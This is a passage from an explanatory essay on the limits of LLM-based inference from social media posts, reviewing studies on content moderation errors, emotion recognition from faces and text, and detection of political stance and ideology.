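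Telling a model to ignore quotations does not seem to be enough. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four LLMs a rule against offensive wording that exempted mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe or dominated the text. On 20,000 online comments, the models applied the rule correctly only 57 to 63 per cent of the time, and the imbalance in their errors was almost entirely towards false alarms. These figures also cover mild and joking words, so they don't measure how well the models handled quotation alone.

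Slurs raise a different difficulty, since members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves with affection or pride. The meaning depends on who is speaking, which the text may not reveal. Fasching and Lelkes tested a related case with sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". For racial slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hate scores of 0.86 to 1.00 and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 0.02 to 0.14. Neither set of scores can be right for every speaker, because someone outside the group may mean the sentence as a taunt while a member may mean it warmly.

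Dialect can mislead a reader who knows every word. In Dublin "deadly" can mean excellent, so "the new night driver is deadly" is a compliment. Research that Fasching and Lelkes review suggests that moderation systems may penalise speakers of African American English disproportionately. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding markers of the speaker's ethnicity changed some of the hate-speech labels that LLMs gave. The share that changed depended on the ethnicity and was smaller for larger models. A reader should take the speaker into account when judging a reclaimed slur, but the label on a complaint about a late bus should not depend on the speaker's ethnicity.

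### Codes, missing context and translation

The number 88 is a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but it can also be a bus number. "88 tonight, who's in?" could be an invitation to a rally or to a shared ride home. Emoji can be ambiguous in the same way. The watermelon emoji often stands for Palestine, whose flag has the same colours, but it also often means the fruit.

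LLMs learn many established codes in training, and a developer can explain a new one in the prompt. But people invent codes partly to get past moderators, so a model will always be behind on some of them. Muminovic tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on 5,080 YouTube comments that two people had labelled with a kappa of 0.83. The models reached F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.86, but all three had trouble with coded insults, sarcasm and slang that mixed languages. One of his examples of an ambiguous comment is "She's always such a queen, right?", which could be admiration or a jab.

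The rest of the thread would often clarify what a comment means. "Go on then, do it" is encouragement under a post about booking a driving test, but could be incitement under a post about burning a depot. Muminovic points out that bullying can consist of many small jabs that look harmless one at a time, so software that scores each comment separately can miss it.

Images matter for the same reason. In *Focus on What You Need*, a system that used both the text and the image of a post detected sarcasm better than the strongest systems that used only one. If someone writes "lovely service as always" above a photograph of a burnt-out bus, a reader needs the photograph to recognize the sarcasm. An agency that stores only the text will read the post as praise, however good its model is.

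More context does not always help. In 2017, according to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used construction vehicles as weapons before, so the photograph made the mistranslation more believable. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, and the police released the man some hours later.

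Current LLMs can read Arabic without translating it first, which removes one source of error, but the people who check their output may still depend on translation. The comments in Muminovic's study were in English, Arabic and Indonesian, and his annotators labelled the Arabic and Indonesian ones with help from fluent speakers and translation tools. If a tool had mistranslated a greeting as a threat, a model that read it correctly would have been marked wrong.

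### Whether models apply the definition they receive

In Mamaev and colleagues' study, the models' terrorism labels changed when the definition did. This shows that models respond to definitions, but not that they respond correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving models the same text under different rules. Besides the rule about offensive wording, one rule covered whether the author showed a harmful purpose and another covered whether the text gave usable instructions for causing harm. Llama 3.1 marked "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" unsafe under both of these rules, although the question contains no instructions and so breaks only the first.

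When the rules about purpose and instructions called for different labels, GPT-5.2 gave the right pair of answers in 17 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7 to 47 per cent. Random guessing would get 25 per cent. When the two rules called for the same label, GPT-5.2 gave the right pair in 59 to 99 per cent of cases. A test that only included cases where the rules agree would therefore make the model look as if it understood both.

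The models also missed many posts with a harmful purpose. On the 20,000 online comments, GPT-5.2 found 94 per cent of those that broke the rule about wording but only 33 per cent of those that broke the rule about purpose. Its accuracy under the rule about purpose was still 91 per cent, because few comments broke that rule.

In this test, GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as how far the author approved of the act described, and fixed formulas turned the scores into the labels treated as correct. When five people checked 200 examples, their majority view matched the labels 82 per cent of the time for wording, 84 per cent for purpose and 98 per cent for instructions. Pairs of these people agreed on purpose only 71 per cent of the time, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were probably defensible readings. That is less likely for instructions, where the labels were far more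 reliable, yet the models often confused instructions with purpose.

Different models also score the same sentence differently. Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, combining 125 groups with hostile, neutral or friendly phrases, and ran them through seven moderation systems. The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool. For hostile sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's tool averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. The widest gap was for friendly sentences about "alt-right members", which Mistral's tool scored at 0.96 and GPT-4o at 0.00. One school's software could report someone for writing something kind about a far-right relative, while another school's software ignored the same post.

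The researchers left hate speech undefined because they wanted to see how each system would interpret it. Part of the disagreement between systems therefore comes from conflicting definitions, as it would among people. When Nakamura and colleagues gave recent models the same instructions, the models mostly agreed, except on texts that also divided human readers. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that LLMs do not share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

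### Which errors have shrunk

Models now make far fewer mistakes about plain statements. Of the 13 LLMs that Nakamura and colleagues tested, only the oldest, Mistral 7B from 2024, did clearly worse than human readers. Newer models also make better use of detailed instructions. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of rules, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64, while Mistral 7B and another small model from 2024 did worse than before. Models may also be making fewer dialect errors, since markers of ethnicity influenced larger models less. The mistranslated greeting was a kind of learning error that better language models should make much less often.

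Progress on sarcasm is slower. On the two benchmarks in *SarcasmReasoner*, the older MiniCPM-o scored 0.58 and 0.59 where Qwen3-Omni scored 0.63 and 0.65.

Newer models were not better at spotting a harmful purpose. On the 20,000 comments, Llama 3.1 found 62 per cent of the cases, GPT-5.2 33 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25 per cent. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, and the newer models differed mainly in flagging fewer comments.

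People will still disagree about how to read some texts, whichever model is used. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models, having people review the texts on which the models differ, and reporting a range for whatever is still ambiguous. If 100 of 1,000 posts clearly express approval of the depot fire and another 50 could be read either way, a researcher can report that between 10 and 15 per cent express approval. That range doesn't help an official who has to decide about the author of one of those 50 posts.

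## From the words of a post to the feelings of its author

A model that labels the post "So happy for everyone who got tickets!" as expressing happiness has labeled the text correctly. The author may still be miserable after queuing for six hours and getting no ticket. A correct label for the text is therefore not enough, on its own, to infer that its author is happy.

Psychologists have argued about a similar inference, from people's faces to their feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. By then, technology companies were selling software that they said could read emotions from faces, and US airport security officers had learned to look for emotions in passengers' faces to find terrorists.

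### Forward and reverse inference

An experimenter who insults volunteers and counts how many scowl is estimating p(scowl | anger), the probability that an angry person scowls. This is a forward inference, from emotion to expression. Software that detects a scowl and reports anger makes a reverse inference, which relies on p(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry. The two probabilities can be very different.

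Suppose a camera films an office worker on 100 occasions, and she is angry on 20 of them. She scowls on 6 of those 20. She also scowls on 8 of the other 80, when she is concentrating or has the sun in her eyes.

p(scowl | anger) = 6 / 20 = 0.30

p(anger | scowl) = 6 / (6 + 8) = 0.43

She is three times as likely to scowl when she is angry as when she isn't, and psychologists publish differences of this kind. But software that reported anger every time she scowled would be wrong more often than right, and it would miss 14 of the 20 occasions when she was angry. When the sign is a flag that software puts on a post, the forward probability is the software's recall and the reverse probability is its precision.

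Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / p(scowl) = 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.14 = 0.43

We therefore cannot infer what a scowl means from an experiment that measures only how often angry people scowl. We also need to know how often a person is angry and how often she scowls for any reason.

Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for treating a facial movement as the expression of an emotion. The same criteria make sense for a phrase in a post.

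| Criterion | For a scowl | For "I can't cope" in a post |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict? | Do people who are struggling write this more often than chance would predict? |
| Specificity | Do they scowl only when angry, and not when confused or hungry? | Do people also write it about a crossword or a very small puppy? |
| Generalizability | Does the pattern hold across studies, situations and cultures? | Does it hold across platforms, age groups and dialects? |
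| Validity | Does independent evidence show that the person is angry? | Does anything apart from the post show that the author was struggling? |

"Reliability" has a narrower meaning here than in psychological testing generally, because it refers to how consistently an emotion goes with a particular sign.

### What the studies of faces found

The review treats reliability of 0.70 to 0.90 as strong evidence for the common belief that each emotion has its own facial expression, 0.40 to 0.69 as moderate and 0.20 to 0.39 as weak. It relies partly on a statistical summary of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which researchers provoked emotions and recorded people's facial movements. The expected expression appeared in 19 per cent of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15 to 25 per cent by emotion. Studies that measured intensity found an average correlation of 0.32 between the expression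 and the emotion. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do not scowl.

Specificity is largely unknown because most studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion. Where researchers did check, they found clear failures. Many psychologists had taken the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of genuine happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

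Validity is the hardest criterion to meet because researchers need an independent way to know what a person feels. No bodily measurement has provided one. Blood pressure, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry, and it also rises in other emotions. Researchers usually ask people how they feel, even though some people are unaware of a feeling or cannot put it into words. Barrett and colleagues advise readers of emotion research to interpret "accuracy" as "agreement", since most studies compare one human judgement with another.

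They conclude that nobody can "confidently infer happiness from just a smile", and that software that tries to read feelings from facial movements alone may lack validity no matter how sophisticated its algorithms are. They think the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on the situation, the person and the culture, but they do not claim that faces are uninformative.

In a later study, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, including Barrett, analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker watching a Porsche reverse into his motorcycle. Participants rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and trained coders recorded which facial muscles the actors had moved. Only fear, happiness and surprise had a typical face that was even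 moderately reliable and specific. Because the actors were performing for a photographer, the result doesn't show how people look when they actually feel these emotions. But if people normally communicated emotion with standard faces, one would expect actors to use them.

### The reply from basic-emotion researchers

The disputed belief owes much to Paul Ekman, who took photographs of posed expressions to New Guinea in the 1960s. Villagers heard a short story and picked the matching face from three photographs. They chose the expected one 80 to 90 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 33 per cent. Ekman's theory and later versions of it are known as basic emotion theory, which treats some emotions as evolved states with their own typical expressions.

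Before the 2019 review, Ekman and the psychologist Dacher Keltner had replied to a newspaper article in which Barrett made a similar case. They wrote that researchers had replicated nearly 200 times the finding that people in different cultures agree on labels for these faces, and that more than 100 studies had measured spontaneous expressions. They also accused Barrett of ignoring the difference between facial movements in general and the particular expressions the theory selects.

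Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, attributes much of that agreement to the method. In one large summary, 95 per cent of the studies had asked people to choose from a short list of words or faces. Someone who is shown a scowl and must choose between anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise cannot answer that the person is groaning at a bad pun. When researchers let people use their own words, the answers vary far more. Similarly, a model that has to choose one of six emotions for every post will assign an emotion even to posts that express none.

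Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues replied to the 2019 review in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (2019). They argued that the six basic emotions are too crude as categories, so testing only those six doesn't test what expressions can reveal in general. They count dozens of emotions, which people express with posture and voice as well as the face. Cowen (2019), in a dissertation also called *Mapping the passions*, explains how a crude test could miss a real connection between emotion and expression. An insult might make one volunteer angry, another embarrassed and a third contemptuous. An experimenter who counts only angry faces would wrongly conclude that the other two were angry but didn't show it.

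This is a serious objection to the figure of 19 per cent, and later research gives it some support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan, and compared them with what the viewers reported feeling. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience. People differed greatly in what they felt about the same video, as we would expect from Cowen's argument.

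Some researchers dispute the larger number of emotions. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) shows that the number researchers find depends on their methods, and reports a criticism by Barrett and colleagues that Cowen and Keltner's statistical technique favours the categories they started with.

Both sides of the dispute accept that faces carry information about feelings and that no emotion always comes with the same expression. Barrett calls the effect of context on a face's meaning uncontroversial. A close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams in 2008 seems to show her screaming in terror, until the viewer sees the whole photograph and learns that she has just beaten her sister at the US Open. Basic-emotion researchers think context adjusts a meaning the face already has, whereas Barrett thinks context helps create the meaning.

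The two sides even recommend similar research, large-scale studies that analyse many signals together with information about the situation. For anyone using software on one person's face, how often the software would be wrong matters more than which theory is right, and it could often misjudge individuals even if a dozen dimensions of experience are predictable.

### How far the critique applies to text

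The percentages from studies of faces don't apply to posts, because people use words differently from facial expressions. Someone who writes "I'm furious that they cut the 11.40 bus" has named the feeling and its cause, which a scowl can't do. The post is also a self-report, the kind of evidence psychologists usually use to check claims about what faces show. A reader who concludes that the author is angry will probably be right.

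But people answer a psychologist's question in private, with little reason to pretend, whereas they write posts for an audience. The judo winners' smiles depended on whether they had an audience. Barrett and colleagues also describe experiments in which young children received a beautifully wrapped but disappointing present, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. The children forced a smile and thanked the adult, though many also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made unhappy remarks. A thank-you note would have conveyed the thanks but not the body language.

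Adults do the same in writing, with more skill and more time to edit. Someone who has just lost a job may post "Excited for the next chapter!" because future employers will read it. Someone else may write "I am actually going to die" because a bakery has run out of cinnamon buns. People conceal strong feelings and exaggerate weak ones, and both habits vary between groups, so a phrase that usually indicates distress on one forum may be a running joke on another.

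A post may also describe a feeling its author no longer has. A facial movement happens while the person is feeling something, but a woman may write calmly about the terror of a car crash ten years after it happened, to persuade her nephew to wear a seat belt. A model can correctly detect fear in her post but wrongly infer that she was afraid when she wrote it.

So the logic of reverse inference applies fully to text, but the practical risk depends on what the post contains. When an author states a feeling, the main risk is that the statement is insincere, exaggerated or old. When a system infers an unstated feeling from tone or subject, there is the further problem that the same words, like a scowl, may accompany many different states. A system should report "the author says they are frightened" and "the author may be frightened" as different results, because anyone acting on a result needs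 to know which kind it is.

### What authors reported about their own posts

Li and colleagues had people label the emotions in their own posts, which gives a direct measure of how well outsiders identify those emotions. They recruited social media users in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages, of women and men, and of Black, white and Asian participants. Each participant uploaded screenshots of at least five posts from the past year and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Of these posts, 44 per cent were text only and the rest had pictures.

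Cowen had helped to build the dataset from which the list came, so the complaint about six crude categories doesn't apply here.

Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, while the other three differed on at least two of these. Five LLMs received the same screenshots and instructions. The researchers combined the answers within each group by majority vote, compared them with the author's labels, and averaged the results over the 28 categories so that rare emotions counted as much as common ones.

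| Who read the post | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Three people similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Three people unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The LLMs' F1 scores for individual emotions ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, and the human readers' from about 0.1 to 0.5. Both did badly on relief, realisation and neutral. Readers similar to the author matched or beat the LLMs on grief, sadness and curiosity. A school looking for distressed pupils would care most about grief and sadness.

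Sharing a background with the author helped people only slightly, and telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race made even less difference. The LLMs' scores changed by a statistically significant amount, but the typical post's F1 stayed at 0.40.

Outsiders recognised emotions well when authors named their feelings. Posts that the author had labelled "joy" and everyone else read correctly contained words such as "happy", and posts that expressed gratitude contained "thank you". Feelings were hard to infer from "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." The author had selected love, excitement and optimism, but a stranger could reasonably see only somebody sharing a picture of a bird.

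These scores are somewhat harsh. If the author ticks "joy" and a reader ticks "excitement", that counts as two mistakes, one for missing an emotion and one for wrongly adding another. An organisation that only wants to know whether a post is cheerful or miserable would probably get scores above 0.40. Some authors also seem to have labelled their posts carelessly. Li and colleagues kept those labels because nobody else can verify what an author feels.

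In another respect the scores are generous, because authors marked the emotions "expressed in the post", which may differ from what they felt while writing it. Someone who wrote "Excited for the next chapter!" without feeling excited could honestly mark excitement, and every reader who agreed would score a point. The study measures how well outsiders recover what authors think they put into their posts. Inferring what authors felt adds another chance of error, which these scores don't include.

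### Why beating human readers is not enough

LLMs identified the authors' emotions more accurately than people did. That is a poor reason to trust such software, even though a company could truthfully advertise it as "better than humans at recognising emotion".

The software was compared with strangers who were paid two dollars to label five to ten posts and spent a minute or two on each. An author's sister would know that the dove replaced one that died in March, and a teacher could ask a pupil what a post meant. If an organisation wants to replace people who know the author or can talk to the author, its software has to do better than those people.

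The LLMs' lead was also entirely in recall. They found half of the emotions that authors had marked, against 29 per cent for the similar readers, but their precision was no higher. Averaged over the categories, about six in ten of the LLMs' labels were ones the author had not chosen. A researcher who wants to miss as little as possible may accept that, but precision matters most to a person whom a system flags.

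Voting may explain some of the LLMs' lead in recall. An emotion counted for a group of three readers only if at least two of them ticked it, and readers choosing from 28 labels often tick different ones. For at least half the posts, the majority labels of readers unlike the author matched none of the author's own. Scored individually, those readers found an average of 35 per cent of the emotions that authors had marked, and readers similar to the author found 39 per cent, though the researchers averaged these figures differently. The LLMs generally agreed with one another more than people did, so more of their labels would have passed a vote.

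The LLMs could also agree because they make the same mistake, as ChatGPT and the human raters did in the speed-dating experiment. A model trained on human writing probably shares many human assumptions about how people express feelings, and it can apply them more consistently than any person.

One measure can be better than another and still not be good enough to use. A thermometer that is usually wrong by five degrees is better than one that is usually wrong by six, but neither is accurate enough for a nurse to rely on. To show that software is valid for a particular use, its developer has to compare its results with the best available evidence of what authors felt and show that the errors are small enough for that use.

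### What newer models could improve

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found three patterns among the posts that outsiders read least accurately, and newer models could correct only some of the errors.

Many came from Reddit discussions, where the rest of the conversation was missing. A current model could use the whole thread if given it, so some of these mistakes are avoidable. Better models should also improve at recognizing sarcasm and telling similar emotions apart, both of which the researchers list as difficult for outsiders.

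Other posts, like the one about the dove, contained few clues. No model can determine from those six words whether the author feels love, pride or boredom. The researchers also give the example "I got a cup of coffee", which can accompany almost any feeling.

In the remaining group, authors had marked their posts "neutral", but outsiders saw emotional language in them. Some of those authors may have chosen the wrong label. Others probably write that way when they feel nothing in particular, and a model that became better at detecting emotional language would be more confidently wrong about them.

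Hong and colleagues' study of baseball fans' comments is also discouraging, because a newer model predicted the fans' own ratings no better than an older one did. A rating of a day at the stadium is a simpler target than 28 emotions, and those fans were answering a survey rather than trying to impress followers.

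## From a stated position to a person's sympathies and ideology

A junior council officer writes "Couldn't agree more!" under her manager's post in favour of new cycle lanes. A reader who labels her comment as support for cycle lanes has read it correctly, but the officer may think the lanes are a waste of money and have written the comment because she wants a good appraisal.

Opinions, like emotions, are hard to infer from a post because the text may not match what its author thinks or feels, but opinions are somewhat easier to check. People vote, join parties and answer surveys, so researchers can compare what a post seems to reveal with what its author did or said elsewhere.

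### Stance, attitude and ideology

Researchers often use "stance" both for what the officer's comment states and for what she thinks. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 28 usages of the word in 19 studies, in fields including linguistics and philosophy. Drawing on social psychology, they distinguish a stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, from an attitude, which is the evaluation a person privately holds. The officer's comment expresses a stance in favour of cycle lanes, but her attitude may be against them, and she would hold it even if she never posted anything.

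Stance also differs from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, a 2025 survey paper, gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. A program that measured only positive and negative words would wrongly classify the author as opposing the policy.

Ideology is broader than a stated position or a sympathy, because it connects a person's attitudes on many subjects. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, cite a review that lists hundreds of definitions of the word. Quantitative researchers usually avoid choosing among them by placing people on a scale from left to right. But a position on that scale can reflect policy preferences, feelings about political groups, or both. Burnham (2023), in *Semantic Scaling*, separates the two, since people can want the same tax rate and still loathe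 each other's parties.

### Where the inference works

The inference works best for politicians. Researchers usually place legislators on a scale by assuming that they tend to vote for bills close to their own position, then finding the positions of legislators and bills that best fit the recorded votes. O'Hagan and Schein used a much cruder method, asking GPT-3.5 to score the US senators who served from 2015 to 2017. Its scores correlated highly with the scale based on votes and with another based on campaign donations.

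GPT-3.5's training data presumably included a great deal about these senators, which would not help it with a stranger, so results for single texts are more relevant. According to *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), earlier research found that a GPT model could identify a senator's party from one anonymous tweet more accurately than experts or lay readers. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 distinguished left-wing from right-wing statements with 98 per cent accuracy on one test set and 84.5 per cent on another.

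Burnham's method shows how to get from single texts to a person's position. A model reads each text together with a hypothesis, such as "The author of this text supports Republicans", and decides whether a human reader would conclude that the hypothesis is true. The researcher then counts how often each person expresses each view. The chance that a post by person i is a conservative post about topic j is

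p = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + αθ))

where θ is the person's ideology, δ sets how common conservative posts on that topic are in general, and α is how strongly ideology affects them. Suppose δ is −2 and α is 1. For a moderate, with θ = 0, the chance is 0.12, and for a conservative, with θ = 1, it is 0.27. A moderate who posts 200 times will then write about 24 conservative posts on the topic, and a conservative who posts 20 times will write about 5. Someone who only counted posts would think the moderate was the more conservative of the two, so the method takes account of how much each person writes.

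Burnham's policy scores for members of Congress matched the scale based on their votes. The method suits party manifestos as well as speeches because both are meant to tell people where a party or politician stands. Older word-counting programs struggled with such material, and Burnham notes that one failed to reproduce experts' placement of European parties.

Politicians are easy to place ideologically, partly because they often talk about politics and want people to know their positions. It also matters less whether they mean what they say. If a senator privately doubts her party's line but always votes for it, placing her by her votes is correct for most purposes.

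Some texts express no position. O'Hagan and Schein got more consistent scores when they first asked the model whether a tweet was ideological. GPT-4, for example, gave no rating to a tweet in which a politician merely announced a re-election campaign. Republican senators' tweet scores matched their overall positions only after the researchers told the model to explain its reasoning before scoring.

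### What people post and what they tell a survey

Ordinary people have no voting record to look up, but researchers can ask them what they think. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) used a large recurring survey in the United States during the Covid pandemic, some of whose respondents had volunteered their Twitter handles. It compared 1,372 tweets by 1,129 of these people with their survey answers about Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines.

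Two of the researchers read each tweet without using a model, judged whether its author was for, against or neutral, and noted how confident they were. A third settled disagreements. The researchers left tweets out of the comparison with the survey if either reader had no confidence at all in their judgment.

Among people who did not give neutral answers in the survey, some of the readers' labels matched those answers more often than others. More than 90 per cent of the people labelled pro-Trump, or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns, had said the same in the survey. But about 30 per cent of those labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer, and about 25 per cent of those labelled anti-Trump had said in the survey that they were voting for him or had done so.

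These percentages depend partly on how the researchers chose the tweets. For each subject, they sampled roughly equal numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral people, although 43 per cent of respondents were for vaccines and only 14 per cent against. If the readers made the same kinds of mistake across all respondents, about 12 per cent of the people they labelled pro-vaccine would be opponents, but up to a quarter of those they labelled anti-vaccine would be supporters. The anti-vaccine label, which looked most trustworthy in the study, could therefore be the less trustworthy one in practice.

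The readers recognised almost none of the neutral people. In the survey, 44 per cent of respondents counted as neutral about vaccines, meaning they were neither extremely likely nor extremely unlikely to have one. Few people seem to tweet that they are undecided. The readers mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no sign of a view, and when a neutral person's tweet did suggest a view, they labelled its author a supporter or an opponent.

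Joseph and colleagues attribute the mismatches to three causes, one of which is timing. Most of the vaccine surveys took place before anyone could get vaccinated, while most of the tweets came from people describing their injections. Some people who had been reluctant in the summer had changed their minds by the winter.

The survey and the tweets also measured different things. The survey ran at regular intervals, whereas people mostly tweet when something happens. When the readers' labels conflicted with the survey, the labels consistently leaned liberal. Twitter's users also leaned left, so some people may have been less willing to express conservative views there. Views on lockdowns were especially hard to infer because lockdowns covered so many policies. Parents tweeted that home schooling had worn them out, but many still supported the lockdown.

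The third cause is error. The two readers agreed on almost every tweet when both were very confident. Neither was very confident about 61 per cent of the lockdown tweets, and their agreement on those was weak (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40). Respondents could also answer carelessly or give somebody else's handle.

Changes of mind cannot explain the whole gap between tweets and survey answers. Some people answered the survey more than once, and two of their answers agreed substantially more often than a tweet and a survey answer the same time apart, whatever the interval. If time were the only cause, the two rates should be about the same. Repeating the same questions probably makes people look more consistent than they are, but that is another difference between surveys and tweets.

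A better reader would correct some of the errors about lockdowns, but it would not help much when a tweet clearly supports masks and its author said in the survey that masks don't work.

More recent evidence on LLMs is consistent with this. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026), people discussed an issue with an AI that was trying to persuade them. A GPT model and two programs that compare texts by converting them into lists of numbers each scored how far people's messages agreed with the AI. The three sets of scores correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.73. Changes in the GPT scores had a significant but modest correlation with the changes in attitude that people reported, while changes in the other programs' scores showed none.

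### Ordinary users are harder than politicians

Researchers had a similar problem when they tried to infer party or ideology from everything a person had tweeted. By 2013, several had reported accuracies above 90 per cent. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, suspected that the people in the test data were too easy to classify, so they tested the same kind of classifier on three groups of Americans. The last column of the table shows the accuracy a program would get by assigning everyone in the group to the more common party.

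| Twitter users | Accuracy | Always guessing the commoner party |
|---|---|---|
| 397 politicians | 91% | 51% |
| 1,837 people who named a party or leaning in their profile | 84% | 53% |
| 262 people who discussed politics but named no party in their profile | 68% | 60% |

Even the third group was easier to classify than the general public. Cohen and Ruths began with 10,000 random users and kept only about 3 per cent of them. Each person kept had used a political hashtag, and at least three of five paid readers had agreed on the person's party after seeing no more than ten tweets. The 68 per cent therefore measures agreement with strangers' guesses. Cohen and Ruths thought it was "virtually impossible" to get good labels for people who never express political views.

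For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2017), Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues recruited 3,938 Americans, most of whom placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. For comparison, they also collected people who followed all four chosen prominent politicians on one side and none of the four on the other. A classifier that used political words separated these partisans with a score of 0.97. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random liberal as more liberal than a random conservative, so guessing would get 0.5. It fell to 0.79 for people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative, and to 0.59 for moderate liberals and moderate conservatives.

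When a program had to choose one of the seven positions, the best method was right 27.6 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for always choosing the most common position. The programs had little evidence about the moderates, because political words made up about 0.4 per cent of what moderates wrote, against nearly 3 per cent for the partisans.

These programs counted words, and today's LLMs read much better. Still, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, found that LLMs also have trouble inferring politics. They gave GPT-4o and o3, another OpenAI model, the Twitter handles of 1,384 people who had described themselves in a survey, and let the models look up the accounts. The models inferred political orientation less accurately than gender, age or social class. With three options (strongly liberal,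 strongly conservative or anything in between), o3 was right less than half the time. GPT-4o did significantly worse on conservatives than on the other two groups. The survey dated from 2018, so some of these people may have changed their views since.

### Guessing a party from small talk

LLMs can do much better with plenty of text and only two answers to choose from. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o whether writers leaned Republican or Democratic, even when they were writing about cars or music. Some of the texts came from Debate.org, where 3,511 users had stated their party. The rest came from about 2,000 Reddit users, and the researchers combined everything a user had written in one forum into a single text.

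GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.65 for single texts from Debate.org and 0.62 for those from Reddit. Guessing would get 0.5. For Reddit texts on non-political subjects alone, GPT-4o reached 0.61, but its score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined all of a person's non-political texts.

Combining guesses from several of a person's texts helps because weak guesses can add up to a fairly good one. If each guess were right 60 per cent of the time and the mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 25 texts would be right about 85 per cent of the time. Real mistakes are not independent. For example, a Democrat who hunts, drives a pickup and lives in rural Wyoming may give the model the same wrong impression in every text.

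GPT-4o also rated its confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. Its least confident guesses were no better than chance, while its most confident ones had an F1 above 0.8, so it makes sense to give them more weight. Take five invented texts by one person:

| Subject | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sourdough | Democratic | 1 |
| Chess | Democratic | 1 |
| The dog's birthday | Democratic | 1 |
| Tesla owners | Republican | 4 |
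| Church | Republican | 5 |

A majority vote classifies this person as a Democrat by three to two. If each guess is weighted by its confidence, the Republican guesses get 9 of the 12 points and the classification changes to Republican. The method that did best in most of the tests used only the texts with the most confident guesses, which here means the one about church. On non-political texts from Debate.org, this method used about 30 per cent of each person's writing and raised the F1 from 0.62 to 0.69.

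The model was most confident about texts with words like "tax" and "abortion", but also about some that mentioned Tesla, Taylor Swift or "boomer". Texts about religion and economics were more revealing than texts about sport or fashion. Lee and colleagues also removed texts that a classifier labelled political, and the results still held.

Classifying these people was easier than classifying random strangers would be. Everyone was either a Republican or a Democrat, in nearly equal numbers, and the model had to choose one party. The sample also included few of the people whom Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found hardest to tell apart.

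The Reddit users were also unusually partisan. The researchers found them in two forums, one for conservatives and one for Democrats, and kept only people whose comments there had a positive average score from other users. They then collected what these people wrote elsewhere. People whose comments are popular with fellow partisans probably use more of the group's vocabulary when discussing cars than the average voter does. The researchers also labeled conservatives as Republicans, although some conservatives strongly dislike the Republican Party.

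Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to people less willing to reveal their politics, or outside the United States. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one may be more accurate. But even among these partisans, GPT-4o's F1 of 0.80 means it put about one person in five in the wrong party.

### Predicting a view without evidence that someone holds it

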